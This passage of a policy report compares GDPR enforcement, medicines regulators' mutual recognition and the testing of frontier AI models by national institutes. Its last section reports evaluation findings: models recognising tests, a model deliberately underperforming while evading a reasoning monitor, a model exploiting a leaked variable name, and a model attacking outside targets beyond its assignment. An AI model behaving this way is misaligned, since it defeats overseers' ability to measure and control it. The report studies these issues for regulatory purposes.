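EU lawmakers responded to the delays by setting deadlines in a 2025 regulation on GDPR procedure. A lead authority must normally submit its draft decision within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge, or within 12 months in simple cases. It can extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months, in complex cases.

The regulation also involves the other authorities earlier. Within three months, the lead authority must send them a summary of the main facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of the investigation. They then have four weeks to comment. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the board for an urgent binding decision. Such a decision could have settled the dispute in the second WhatsApp case before the investigation rather than after it.

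The deadlines are fairly loose. The first WhatsApp draft took about 24 months, which would fit within the extended 27-month limit, and a late decision remains valid. But a missed deadline can help a complainant who takes an authority to court for failing to deal with a complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of an urgent need to act can impose a temporary measure in its own country.

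The regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and most of its provisions cover only investigations opened or complaints lodged after that date. Evidence on whether it speeds up cases will not be available for some time.

### No choice of EU regulator for the model itself

An AI developer cannot change who supervises its model by moving its European headquarters from Dublin to Paris, because the Commission has exclusive competence everywhere in the EU. Christoph sees this as a way to avoid the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement across 27 national authorities. The Commission also wants to centralise more of consumer law, where it can currently only help national authorities coordinate. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission proposed in November that it investigate large cases itself and fine companies up to 6%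 of their turnover.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computational operations. A developer that stays below this threshold avoids the stricter duties, but the Commission still supervises it, whereas in banking the size threshold helps determine which authority supervises a bank.

| System | What decides who acts | Who can step in if that authority is slow | How a company can influence the choice |
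|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Which authority is well placed | The Commission | By deciding where to apply for leniency |
| Banking | Mainly the bank's size | The ECB, for smaller banks | By staying below the threshold |
| Data protection | The company's main establishment | Other authorities, with temporary national measures | By moving its main establishment |
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Act names the Commission | No other regulator | By keeping the model off the EU market |

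Because the AI Office has exclusive competence, no national authority can test a model under the Act if the Office is slow to do so. In the other systems, as the third column shows, at least one other body can step in for some cases. The average length of the Commission's competition cases is a reason to take the risk of delay seriously, although examining a model need not take as long as proving a cartel.

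### Withholding a model or feature from the EU

A company that wants to avoid the Commission altogether can release a product elsewhere and leave out the EU. Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in this way at least three times:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. The following month the DPC said that Google had not given it enough information about how the service would protect personal data. Bard reached the EU in July, after Google had made changes.
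- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features and two other functions from EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and said that the law's requirements could force it to weaken privacy and security.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU. It cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main concern was whether it could train models on European users' data under the GDPR.

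These cases are good evidence that companies will leave the EU out of a launch, but not that model testing drives them away. None of the three companies blamed the AI Act's rules on evaluation, and all three decisions came before the Commission could enforce those rules. The companies' stated reasons also call for some caution, because a company in a dispute with regulators can use a product delay to pressure them. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision as an admission that its features would harm competition.

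Meta's decision comes closest to forum shopping. The company still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law was almost the same as the EU's, so the text of the law cannot explain why Meta treated the two markets differently. Meta seems to have reacted to how it expected regulators to apply the law. Faster or clearer answers from a regulator can attract a company as much as leniency can.

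Withholding a model from the EU works less well when anyone can download its parameters. Meta's licence denied companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models directly, but it allowed people in the EU to use products that others had built on them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. The AI Office can then examine the model, but that company may know little about how the original developer trained it.

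### Choosing an institute, a product structure or a level of scrutiny

Developers can choose which national institutes to work with, at least where their own government does not object. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 release, which reportedly bypassed the UK institute, is an example, but it does not show that Anthropic expected an easier test in the United States. A developer might also care more about avoiding bad press than about getting a lenient test, which would give it some reason to prefer the NSA's classified tests to an institute that publishes findings. No known case shows a developer choosing a tester for that reason.

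The structure of a product can also change its supervisor, but the Digital Omnibus makes this difficult. Its rule covers whole corporate groups, so a developer could not put its chatbot under a national authority by setting up a subsidiary to sell it. It would have to license the model to a separate company and give up control of the product, which is a large sacrifice for a different regulator. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this, but the rule has applied only since August.

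Developers can also affect how closely the Commission supervises them by choosing whether to sign the Code of Practice. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to place more trust in signatories. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail, Christoph explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, while Meta had not. Lighter supervision of signatories makes sense if the code's commitments are demanding and the AI Office checks that developers meet them. If it doesn't check, signing could become an easy way to reduce scrutiny.

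### Choosing a paid auditor

Companies have the most direct opportunity for forum shopping when they hire and pay their own examiners, as under the Illinois audit law. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, which would start a "race to the bottom". He thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something had gone wrong would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor who approves everything.

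He made this prediction before the audits had begun, but an experiment in another field supports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a random group of plants, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and have other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

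The parallel is imperfect because an inspector can repeat a pollution reading with a standard instrument, while two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. This probably makes the problem worse, since a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false measurement. But leading AI developers have reputations to protect, so they might gain more from a strict auditor's approval than an unknown factory would.

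Governments can limit the choice without employing all the auditors, for example by licensing them, as the federal bills propose. The June draft also required rules on conflicts of interest. The EU goes further when it evaluates models, because the Commission picks any outside experts itself. When a high-risk AI system needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Act lets the provider choose among the notified bodies, so the incentive that worries Bullock exists in Europe too. It is weaker for systems under the AI Office, because the Commission arranges their assessments.

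### How a strict market can raise standards elsewhere

Strict rules can also spread to other markets instead of driving companies away, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company may follow a large market's strict standard everywhere because making separate versions costs more than meeting the standard. The effect depends on the market being too valuable to leave and the product being hard to split into regional versions.

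AI models partly fit this description. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so if the Commission made a developer retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability, the developer would have good reason to sell the retrained model worldwide. Safeguards and features are easier to vary by region. A developer could switch on an extra filter for European users only, just as Apple could switch off features for them.

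Rules can also spread through lawmakers, as California's disclosure rules did to New York, Illinois and the June draft in Congress. There is less evidence that a strict testing regime in one place improves model testing elsewhere, partly because the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation.

The later history of the withheld products partly supports Bradford's argument. Google released Bard in the EU about two months after its wider launch, and Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, so both companies delayed their products rather than giving up the market. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, but the licence for its Llama 4 models, released the following month, still excluded companies based there.

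## How medicines regulators share and recognise assessments

Medicines regulators have shared work for decades, and some are legally required to accept each other's findings. An EU country must normally accept another member state's assessment of a medicine if the company applies through certain routes. The EU and the United States accept each other's factory inspections but not each other's drug approvals. Regulators in several other countries exchange draft reviews and then decide separately.

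### The central route in the EU

A company can apply to sell a medicine throughout the EU by sending one application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). It has to use this central route for some products, including gene therapies and cancer drugs with a new active substance.

EMA's committee for human medicines, whose members come mainly from national regulators, picks two members to lead the assessment. Their teams at two national agencies examine the evidence and write their reports independently, as EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* explains. By day 120 the committee has a list of questions for the company. The official limit is 210 days, but the clock stops while the company prepares its answers, so the assessment usually takes about a year. The limit can be 150 days for medicines of major public health interest.

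The committee then gives an opinion, but EMA cannot approve the medicine itself. The European Commission makes the formal decision within 67 days, according to *What should you know about EU and US Drug Approval?*, and an approval is valid in every member state.

The central route deliberately has two teams assess the same evidence, but the other 25 member states don't have to repeat the work. The company has no say in which agencies do the assessment.

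### Routes through a reference state

Many other medicines, including most generics, reach the market through national approvals. If a company wants to sell such a medicine in several countries, one of them acts as the reference state and assesses it for the rest. The decentralised route is for medicines that no member state has approved yet:

1. The company sends the same application to every country where it wants to sell the medicine, and chooses one of them as the reference state.
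2. The reference state writes an assessment report and drafts the official product information.
3. The other countries approve these documents or object.
4. Once they agree, each country has 30 days to issue its own approval.

The mutual recognition route is for medicines that one member state has already approved. That country becomes the reference state and sends the others its existing report, updated if necessary.

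Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the reference state in a decentralised procedure has 120 days to prepare its drafts, and the other countries have 90 days to approve them. New legislation will shorten these periods. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, and the legislation enters into force on 23 December, but most of it applies only from December 2028.

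| Step | Current limit | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central route: committee's opinion | 210 days | 180 days |
| Decentralised route: reference state's report | 120 days | 105 days |
| Decentralised route: other countries' approval | 90 days | 75 days |
| Mutual recognition: reference state's report | 90 days | 30 days, or 90 if a country asks for an update |
| Mutual recognition: other countries' approval | 90 days | 60 days |

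The revised limits for the two national routes come from the Council of the EU's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the compromise text from February. Madan (2025) reported in *EU Regulatory Reform For Medicinal Products* that Parliament had wanted to give the other countries only 60 days in both routes. The compromise gives them 75 in the decentralised route, where no regulator has yet approved the medicine. The total limit for the decentralised route falls from 210 days to 180. For mutual recognition, it falls from 180 days to 90, or 150 with an updated report.

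The compromise text also prevents countries from assessing the same medicine separately. If a national regulator learns that another member state is examining or has approved a medicine, it must refuse to start work on the application and direct the company to one of the shared routes. A company that gets a medicine approved in one country normally has to wait a year before using mutual recognition, unless another country expresses interest. The wait gives companies a reason to choose the decentralised route from the start, so the other countries see the evidence before anyone has approved the medicine.

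A country that the company left out can ask to join within 30 days if it has public health reasons. The rule's main purpose is to get medicines to patients in countries that companies might otherwise ignore. Without it, a company could also avoid a strict regulator by not applying in that regulator's country, though it would lose sales there.

### When a country objects

To reject the reference state's assessment, a country has to claim a potential serious risk to public health and explain its reasons in detail. EU guidance defines such a risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine will affect public health. Countries therefore have to accept many assessments even when they would have weighed the evidence differently.

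The dispute goes first to a coordination group with one representative from each member state. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the countries involved have 60 days to agree. If they fail, EMA's committee examines the dispute and the Commission makes a decision that binds them all. Countries that accepted the assessment can approve the medicine in the meantime if the company asks them to, but they have to follow the final decision.

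The revised procedure keeps the 60 days but makes the committee's involvement optional. If the countries cannot agree, the coordination group sends the majority's position and the dissenting views to the Commission, which can decide without a new scientific opinion. Skipping the committee saves up to 60 days, or more if the company would have asked it to re-examine its opinion. But the Commission may then have to settle a scientific disagreement based on a majority among the national regulators. That seems acceptable for a familiar question about a generic drug, but riskier when the evidence is new.

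Formal disputes are uncommon. Between 2006 and 2013, fewer than one in twenty applications through these routes went to the coordination group, and only a minority of those went on to EMA's committee. The low rate is partly evidence that regulators agree, but a regulator with doubts may decide that a formal objection is not worth the work or that it cannot prove a serious risk. In the early years of mutual recognition, companies also withdrew applications from countries that objected, which kept those disagreements out of arbitration.

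### The EU–US agreement on factory inspections

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, which covers matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and quality control. For years, EU and American inspectors often visited the same plants. In 1998 the two sides agreed to recognise each other's inspections once each had judged the other's inspectorates equivalent to its own. They planned to finish these assessments in three years but never did, so recognition did not begin.

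The EU and the US tried again in 2014 to recognise each other's inspections. Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed audits in which EU countries checked each other's inspectorates. They also reviewed each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training and inspection reports. European auditors examined the FDA in turn, and in June 2017 the European Commission confirmed that the FDA could carry out inspections to an equivalent standard.

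A revised agreement took effect on 1 November 2017, when the FDA had approved the inspectorates of only eight member states. The FDA judged each country separately and recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, five years after the second attempt began and 21 years after the original agreement. Both sides had experienced inspectors and similar rules from the start, so they spent most of that time establishing that each could trust the other's work.

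Each side now normally uses the other's report on a factory instead of sending its own inspectors. It may also choose to use the other's reports on factories in third countries, such as India or China. European importers no longer have to retest batches of covered medicines from the United States if the manufacturer has tested them there. In 2023 the two sides extended the agreement to veterinary medicines.

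The agreement covers many finished medicines and their active ingredients. It excludes human blood, tissues and organs, and initially left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason to.

Neither side has to recognise the other's drug approvals. Inspectors check whether a factory follows agreed rules, which is a relatively narrow question. To approve a medicine, a regulator must judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and two competent regulators can disagree about that even when they trust each other's inspectors. Recognising approvals would also transfer much more power than recognising inspections, because a foreign agency could in effect decide which drugs patients may take.

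Recognition can depend on the inspectorate itself rather than on its country's membership of a political union. The FDA had already audited the British regulator, and a separate agreement let the two continue recognising each other's inspections after the UK left the EU's system.

### Cooperation that leaves each regulator its own decision

Project Orbis is an FDA programme, begun in 2019, in which regulators review cancer drugs together. Regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK have taken part, but EMA is not a full partner. A company applies separately in each participating country, and the regulators discuss the evidence and share reviews.

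If one of the FDA's partner regulators receives a drug application within about a month of the FDA, it can review the drug at the same time and raise questions before any regulator has decided. If the FDA has already approved the drug, it can share its completed review, but the partner can no longer influence the American decision. In either case, each regulator decides for itself under its own law.

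De Claro and colleagues reported in 2020 that regulators received 60 applications for 16 projects in the first year and had granted 38 approvals by the time of the analysis. The programme mainly shortens the delay between an American approval and approvals elsewhere. It does less to reduce companies' paperwork, because they still have to apply in each country. A mistake in the FDA's review could influence several partners at once, especially if they join late and have little time to check it.

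Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK divide some assessments more evenly in another programme, the Access Consortium. One regulator might assess the clinical trials while another assesses how the company makes the drug. They comment on each other's work, and then each decides whether to approve the medicine. The programme saves more effort than Project Orbis if each regulator trusts the others enough not to repeat their assessments.

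The UK has also used reliance unilaterally since January 2024. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, can base its assessment on an approval by one of several trusted counterparts, including EMA and the FDA. It aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others, and it can still refuse the medicine. The foreign regulator does not have to recognise British approvals in return, so the UK could set this up without a treaty.

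Regulators can also cooperate before a company has results to submit. In parallel scientific advice, EMA and the FDA discuss a company's trial plans with the company and each other, then each gives its own advice. If they agree on the design, one trial can serve both applications, which may save more time and money than sharing the later reviews. If they disagree, the company finds out before it has paid for the trial.

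### How often independent regulators agree

In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Kashoki and colleagues examined 107 new medicines that companies had submitted to both the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration. The agencies agreed on whether to approve them in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted decisions.

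The agencies disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a medicine worked, even from the same data. The next most common reason was that the company had given them different clinical data. Disagreements of this second kind reveal little about whether one agency could have relied on the other, because the agencies had not assessed the same evidence.

The study is good evidence that recognition would rarely have changed the basic decision, but it probably overstates how closely the agencies' judgements match. Both approve most of the applications they receive. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. EMA and the FDA also talk to each other regularly and can share confidential information, so their decisions are not fully independent. Staff of the two agencies carried out the study. They had good access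 to the records but also an interest in the result.

The sample also leaves out medicines that a company submitted to only one of the agencies. Lau and Seifert (2025) point out in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* that some drugs are never authorised in certain regions. A company that expects a refusal in Europe may not apply there, and the agreement rate would not reflect that decision.

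Agreement also looks weaker in a more detailed comparison. *FDA first to global follow-on* examines cancer drugs that the FDA approved through expedited procedures and regulators elsewhere approved later. It grades each later approval on a six-level scale, according to whether the regulator used a similar procedure, relied on the same main trials and interpreted them in the same way:

- In Europe, 19 of 28 approvals (68%) were on the second level. EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis.
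- In Australia, 5 of 18 (28%) matched the FDA's approval fully.
- In Japan, 9 of 15 (60%) were on the fifth level. The regulator used the same main trials but followed a standard process.

The study covers only drugs that the later regulators approved, so it cannot show how often they refused a drug that the FDA had accepted. Two regulators can approve the same drug for partly different reasons, as the study shows, and those differences could affect which patients may receive the drug or what further trials the company must run.

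The Australian cases also show that agreement does not save time by itself. Reviews that fully matched the FDA's took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the others. There were only five full matches, so a real difference could easily have been missed. But there is no reason to expect a regulator that repeats all the work to finish faster because it reaches the same answer.

The FDA and EMA have disagreed over two recent Alzheimer's drugs. The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 based on its effect on deposits in the brain, although the two main trials had given conflicting results about whether it helped patients. EMA's committee recommended refusing it that December. The committee also recommended refusing a later drug, lecanemab, in July 2024, but in November it recommended approval for a narrower group of patients at lower risk of side effects. Lecanemab would count as agreement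 in a simple tally of final decisions, even though the FDA had approved it for more people.

### Choosing a reference state and sharing a mistake

In the decentralised route, the company chooses the reference state. It may want a regulator with expertise in its type of drug, or one that can start soon, since agencies limit how many cases they take. It may also want a lenient one. National agencies receive fees for this work, so they have a reason to attract applicants.

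The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis argued in *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000) that this competition had put pressure on national agencies to review drugs faster. Faster reviews are a benefit when they come from greater efficiency, but an agency can also save time by checking less, which is dangerous. Unlike a company that hires its own auditor, a drug company cannot rely on its chosen regulator alone, because the other countries read its report and can object. That protection is weaker if they lack the time or staff to read the report closely.

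Recognition can also spread an error that no reader of the report could have detected. In 2014, French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that ran studies comparing generic drugs with the originals, and found that staff had falsified heart tracings over at least five years. Regulators across the EU had accepted GVK's studies, and in January 2015 EMA recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that depended on them.

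Separate assessments would probably not have prevented this, because every country would have read the same false data. The French inspectors found the problem by visiting the site that produced the data, and the other countries could then act on their findings. A system that relies on shared assessments therefore needs someone to check the underlying evidence. Having all 27 countries visit the same site would add little, but if nobody visits, the error remains in all of them.

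### The breast implant scandal

Recognition failed more seriously with medical devices. In the EU, the manufacturer of a riskier device hires a notified body, usually a private company, whose certificate allows the device to be sold throughout the EU. Most devices do not need a regulator's approval before sale.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used this system to sell breast implants. It told its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, that it used approved medical silicone, but it filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, and PIP's employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In those years, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants, either of which might have revealed the fraud.

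French regulators inspected PIP in March 2010 after reports that its implants were rupturing unusually often, and took the implants off the market. By then at least 300,000 women around the world had received them. The company's founder later went to prison for fraud.

The American regulator, the FDA, had inspected PIP's plant much earlier, in 2000, and sent the company a public warning letter listing violations of manufacturing rules. The letter concerned implants filled with salt water, so it did not reveal the industrial silicone. It still gave European authorities a reason to look more closely at the manufacturer, but no procedure required anyone to follow it up.

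In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally required TÜV Rheinland, as the notified body, to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records. However, a notified body did have to take all the necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, though the company had always maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud.

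The fraud would have been hard for any assessor to detect from documents, but under this system the assessor also had little reason to search for it, since PIP was a paying customer and could have hired another body. Other countries had no assessment of their own to compare with the certificate. The EU has since tightened its rules, though manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and experts from other member states and the Commission help assess the bodies themselves.

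### What recognition required

Regulators needed common standards before they could use each other's work. EU law sets the same tests of quality, safety and efficacy for every member state. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States have worked on common technical guidelines since 1990. They also created a standard application format, so reviewers in Tokyo and Washington can find the same trial in the same part of the file. Regulators with common standards can still reach different decisions, as they did on the Alzheimer's drugs, but the standards make it possible to find where they disagree.

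The EU and the FDA also examined how inspectors worked, because an agency can have good rules and apply them badly. They assessed each authority separately, and under their agreement either side can stop recognising one that no longer meets the standard. In the PIP case, countries accepted certificates from a body whose inspections had not been checked as closely.

The assessment also has to stay linked to an identifiable product. A drug application specifies the ingredients, dose and manufacturing process, and the company needs approval for important changes. Another regulator can therefore tell whether a medicine is the one in the report, which is much harder with an AI model that its developer keeps updating. PIP broke this link by selling a different product from the one on its certificate.

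Regulators needed confidentiality rules before they could share full reports. EMA and the FDA have had arrangements for exchanging confidential information since 2003, but for years the FDA removed trade secrets from inspection reports before sending them to Europe. In August 2017, just before the inspection agreement took effect, a new commitment allowed the FDA to share complete reports.

Regulators also need a procedure for disputes. Within the EU, the coordination group has a deadline for resolving them, and the Commission can impose a decision. The EU and the United States discuss problems in a joint committee, and each keeps the right to carry out its own inspection. The EU-US arrangement is enough for factory visits, where one extra inspection costs relatively little, but a binding agreement on drug approvals would need a stronger way to settle disagreements.

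Finally, member states have kept the right to suspend the use of a centrally approved medicine on their territory if urgent action is essential to protect health, but they must tell the Commission and EMA by the next working day. In March 2021, several countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. EMA's safety committee concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. Germany, France and Italy resumed using it the next day, but Denmark dropped it from its main programme in April.

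## When one authority can rely on another's test of an AI model

Tests of AI models only partly meet the conditions that medicines regulators set for accepting each other's work, and no public body is legally required to accept another's result. An authority can still use a foreign test as evidence and make its own decision, but it has to know which model the testers had and how they tested it.

### Which version the testers had

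AI developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and may change the model again after release. Outside testers often get a checkpoint from shortly before release. For example, Apollo Research had three days with a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

Two checkpoints of one model can perform differently. The UK institute, AISI, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. The newer one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that gap. But the newer checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no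 earlier model had managed. An authority that relied on the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated the newer one, even though both have the same model name.

Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on 17 November. Two authorities could compare digital fingerprints of a model's trained parameters to check whether they had tested the same file. But a fingerprint would not show whether a small change to the file mattered, so they would still need the developer to explain what it had changed, or would have to repeat part of the test.

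### Which safeguards were on

OpenAI gives approved security specialists less restricted access to its models, called Daybreak Blue. When testers asked Astra to write code proving that a software flaw was exploitable, it completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. An authority that received only one of these figures could badly misjudge the risk, and developers do not always publish the figure a regulator would want. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which came out two days before the release, reports benchmark results under Daybreak Blue rather than standard access.

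Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, but it refused to answer many of them. OpenAI also calculated a score of 90% by counting every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. The company's warning threshold was 80%, so two authorities could look at the same answers and disagree about whether the model had crossed it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities, instead left refused questions out of its scores.

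### Secret questions, prompts and tools

If a model has seen the test questions in training, its score is weak evidence of what it can do with new problems. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built a private version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on these was 31.5%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the public test gives partial credit and combines five attempts, but the private score is better evidence of what the model can do with an unfamiliar flaw.

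An authority therefore has good reason to keep its questions secret, but then another authority cannot check whether they are good. OpenAI retired a protein test after finding that a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. Some checkpoints had used the name to infer that only one of the five answers was right. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. A regulator that received only the score could not have noticed it.

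The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of task. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked outside targets. Its methods included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

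Those figures come from OpenAI's system card. Later that month, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much higher rate from AISI's own publication. AISI may have used a different version of the task or counted different actions. A regulator in Brussels with only the two rates could not tell whether the model, the task or the counting had changed.

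### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tablet, an AI model might behave differently because a regulator is watching. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An agent that UK AISI tested in an isolated environment even identified the institute by name, according to *Updates on AISI's work*.

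Models can also hide their abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The experiment shows that testers would probably not notice if Astra had underperformed on its own initiative, but it does not show that this has ever happened, because Astra was following instructions.

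An authority can rely more safely on another's finding of danger than on its finding of safety. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it has that ability, provided the network was realistic and the testers did not help. If the testers find nothing, the model may be harmless, but they may also have had too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound on what a model can do. AI testers would therefore do better to start by passing on warnings, unlike medicines regulators, which mostly pass on approvals.

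A warning from a test can still be misleading. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. AISI was running further experiments on this.

### Secrecy and disputes

The NSA measures hacking ability with classified tasks, so a foreign regulator cannot check whether the tasks were suitable or which version of the model the agency tested. The Commission would also struggle to base a fine on a classified finding. The AI Act requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer reply, and a developer can hardly answer evidence it is not allowed to see. Trade secrets are easier to handle. EMA and the FDA exchange them under confidentiality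 arrangements, and AI testers could do the same with private test questions.

AI institutes have no equivalent of the EU coordination group that settles disagreements over medicines. This would matter if one authority had to accept another's result, but it matters little as long as each makes its own decision, because two institutes that disagree can publish different conclusions.

### The joint testing exercises

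The United States and the United Kingdom came closest to a shared test of an unreleased model in 2024. That April, their institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies deployed them, and reports on the tests appeared in November and December. The American institute has since become CAISI, with a new remit. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute, AISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. They did not need an American developer's consent for that test, so it is weak evidence about whether they could still share access to an unreleased American model.

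A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has concentrated on how to test. It began in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have published three joint exercises.

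In the November 2024 pilot exercise, the members ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results, as NIST explains. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it with six other members, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

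The July 2025 exercise was the largest so far and tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools on their own. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not among them. The participants split the work into two strands.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two anonymised models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In its best language, the better model behaved safely in about 57% of cases, while the other model's highest rate was about 35%. The highest rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations reached about 99%, though the models and topics were different.

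In this strand, two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades in their own languages. One AI grader disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and they were more lenient in most languages. Two institutes that test the same model on the same tasks could therefore report different safety rates if one uses human graders and the other uses AI graders.

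The UK led the strand on hacking. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of tasks. They began with identical settings, and then each team changed different ones:

- More randomness in the model's answers lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's.
- Doubling the amount of text that a model could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.
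- Faults in the test computers turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The second result may not hold for stronger models. AISI has since found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. If two authorities use different limits, they may disagree about a model for that reason alone.

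The exercise was meant to improve methods, and UK AISI's summary describes the effects of different settings instead of comparing the teams' scores. The summary therefore does not show how often separate teams reach the same conclusion about the same model, which is the most important question for reliance. Researchers have compared 107 decisions on medicines by EMA and the FDA, but nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI institutes.

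In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and published a best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on matters such as setting objectives and choosing tests. The network does not appear to have published another joint test.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

Medicines regulators audited each other's inspectors before relying on them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's attempt to decide who is fit to evaluate a model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception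 is important because evaluators are scarce, and companies that use it must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, it put a proposal to 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published its report on 21 October. Evaluators should know the field concerned, such as biology or hacking, have the skills to test models for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

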